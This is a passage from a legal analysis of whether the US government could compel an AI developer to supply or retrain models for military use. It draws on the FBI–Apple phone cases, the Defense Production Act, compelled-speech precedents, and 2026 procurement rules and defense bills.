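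No appeals court decided which judge was right, because the FBI got into both phones without Apple. The day before Pym's hearing in March, the government told her that an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the phone, and a week later it said the method had worked. In New York, prosecutors had asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein but withdrew the request in April after someone gave them the passcode.

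The government would have a stronger legal basis for compelling an AI developer than it had for compelling Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps in courts' other powers. But compliance would also burden the developer more than it would have burdened Apple, which could have used its software on one phone and then destroyed it. The military would use a retrained model for as long as it stayed useful. A dispute over a model might also become moot before an appeal, since a Department that urgently needs a model will keep looking for another supplier during the litigation.

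### Whether retraining is compelled speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment by making it write code against its will. Pym never ruled on this. An AI developer could make a similar argument in three steps:

1. Code is speech.
2. A developer's training choices are editorial choices.
3. An order to retrain a model forces the developer to express something it rejects.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is the best-known authority for treating code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed the kind of license it required for exporting weapons. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The decision has limited value as authority because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so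 that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never happened. In 2000, however, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

But code also controls machines, and the government can regulate that function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. The reasoning in *Bernstein* applies even less well to a model's weights, because nobody can read them to learn an idea. A developer would have a stronger claim if it relied on the principles its staff write for training or on the model's output to users.

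A developer would cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to argue that training is editorial. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is at least as deliberate as a platform's rules on posts.

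Several justices doubted that this reasoning covers AI. Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform would still be expressing its own views if it let an AI tool decide what counted as hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, raised a related doubt about algorithms that make decisions their creators cannot explain. A developer chooses general principles and training examples but does not choose each answer. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the chatbot service Character.AI was speech. The developer's best reply is that an order to delete a written principle targets a choice that people made, even if the principle's effect on the model is unpredictable.

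The hardest step in a military supplier's argument is showing that forced retraining compels expression. The developer could cite *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to carry. The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people, and Congress passed a law threatening their universities' federal funds. The Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that hosting recruiters did not make a school endorse them and that schools remained free to criticize the policy. It added that Congress could have required access directly.

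Like the law schools in Rumsfeld v. FAIR, which could host military recruiters and still criticize military policy, Anthropic could supply a model and publicly condemn how the military used it. Few people would mistake a classified target list for a statement of the company's beliefs. The developer can answer that retraining makes its engineers write examples of conduct they think is wrong, while hosting recruiters did not require law schools to rewrite their lectures. This difference is real, but it helps the developer more against some orders than others. The compelled speech claim would be strong if the government ordered the developer to train its model to tell users that autonomous weapons are safe. But a court would probably see an order to stop the model from refusing to rank radar tracks by threat as an engineering requirement.

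The argument is weaker still against an order that only removes usage restrictions, because the model would produce the same words as before. Even a developer that wins on all three points can still lose. If a court considers the order a regulation of what software does, the government needs only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the order and that interest, as in the TikTok case. If the court considers it an order to express a viewpoint, the government has to show that no less restrictive measure would work, which is difficult when other suppliers will sell the government a comparable model without the safeguard.

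### New terms and bills in 2026

Hegseth's January memorandum applies only to the Department of War, but other agencies have taken similar steps. In March the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would let the government use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the clause would override a supplier's commercial license terms, including terms the government had already accepted. The agency then delayed the rollout and took comments until April 3.

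A supplier agrees to an "any lawful" use clause by signing the contract, so the clause does not compel anyone. But signing would weaken the supplier's position against a later order under the Defense Production Act, because a supplier that had accepted the clause for civilian agencies could hardly claim that its regularly established terms forbade some lawful uses.

On June 5 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A presidential memorandum can direct agencies to use powers they already have, such as ending a contract, but it cannot create a power to make a company retrain a model.

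Congress does not appear to have passed any law in 2026 that requires "any lawful use" terms or protects a supplier that refuses them. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reported that a House committee rejected it 16–25. The committee's chairman, French Hill, worried about "undercutting all government authority". He also said the Act should be about managing scarcity. A developer could quote that remark to oppose an order to change a model that is not scarce.

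A court can infer little about compulsion from the vote. Only one committee voted, whereas in 1947 Congress as a whole declined to give presidents the power Truman later claimed. Its members were also voting on whether to protect suppliers, not on whether to conscript them. In April the same committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies readily, so the limit would restrain them less than it seems to.

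Other bills would regulate the military's conduct. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization, spying on Americans with AI, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put milder rules into its annual defense bill. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a way for operators to shut a system down, and would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The House version gives the Department more freedom. By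 mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still a committee text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

### If Congress gave the order

A law that clearly required developers to supply or retrain models would settle most of the statutory argument. The President would be acting with Congress's authorization, which is when Jackson considered presidential power strongest, and Black's remark that Congress can draft businesses would favor the government. In *FAIR*, the Court said that judges defer most when Congress legislates to raise and support armies. The developer could still demand fair payment and claim compelled speech, but the speech claim would be against both Congress and the President.

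A law that only required an "any lawful use" clause in defense contracts would be even easier to defend in court, since a developer could avoid the clause by not selling to the military. But such conditions have limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to dictate the groups' own beliefs. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require unrestricted use of the models the military buys, but it would have much more trouble requiring every defense supplier to declare that AI needs no limits on surveillance.

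By contrast, if a law protected suppliers' restrictions, the President would have to defend an order that Congress had forbidden. Congress could also change the dispute by restricting how the military uses AI, without mentioning suppliers. Rozenshtein argues that the fight arose because Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI. If a statute banned AI surveillance of Americans, an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer permit it, and a developer would have less reason to refuse the clause. The Senate committee's bill would not ban autonomous weapons, which it largely accepts. Even where the law already forbids a use, a developer might want its own contract term forbidding it. If the Department broke the law in secret, the developer would probably have no right to sue under the statute, but it could end a contract that the Department had violated.
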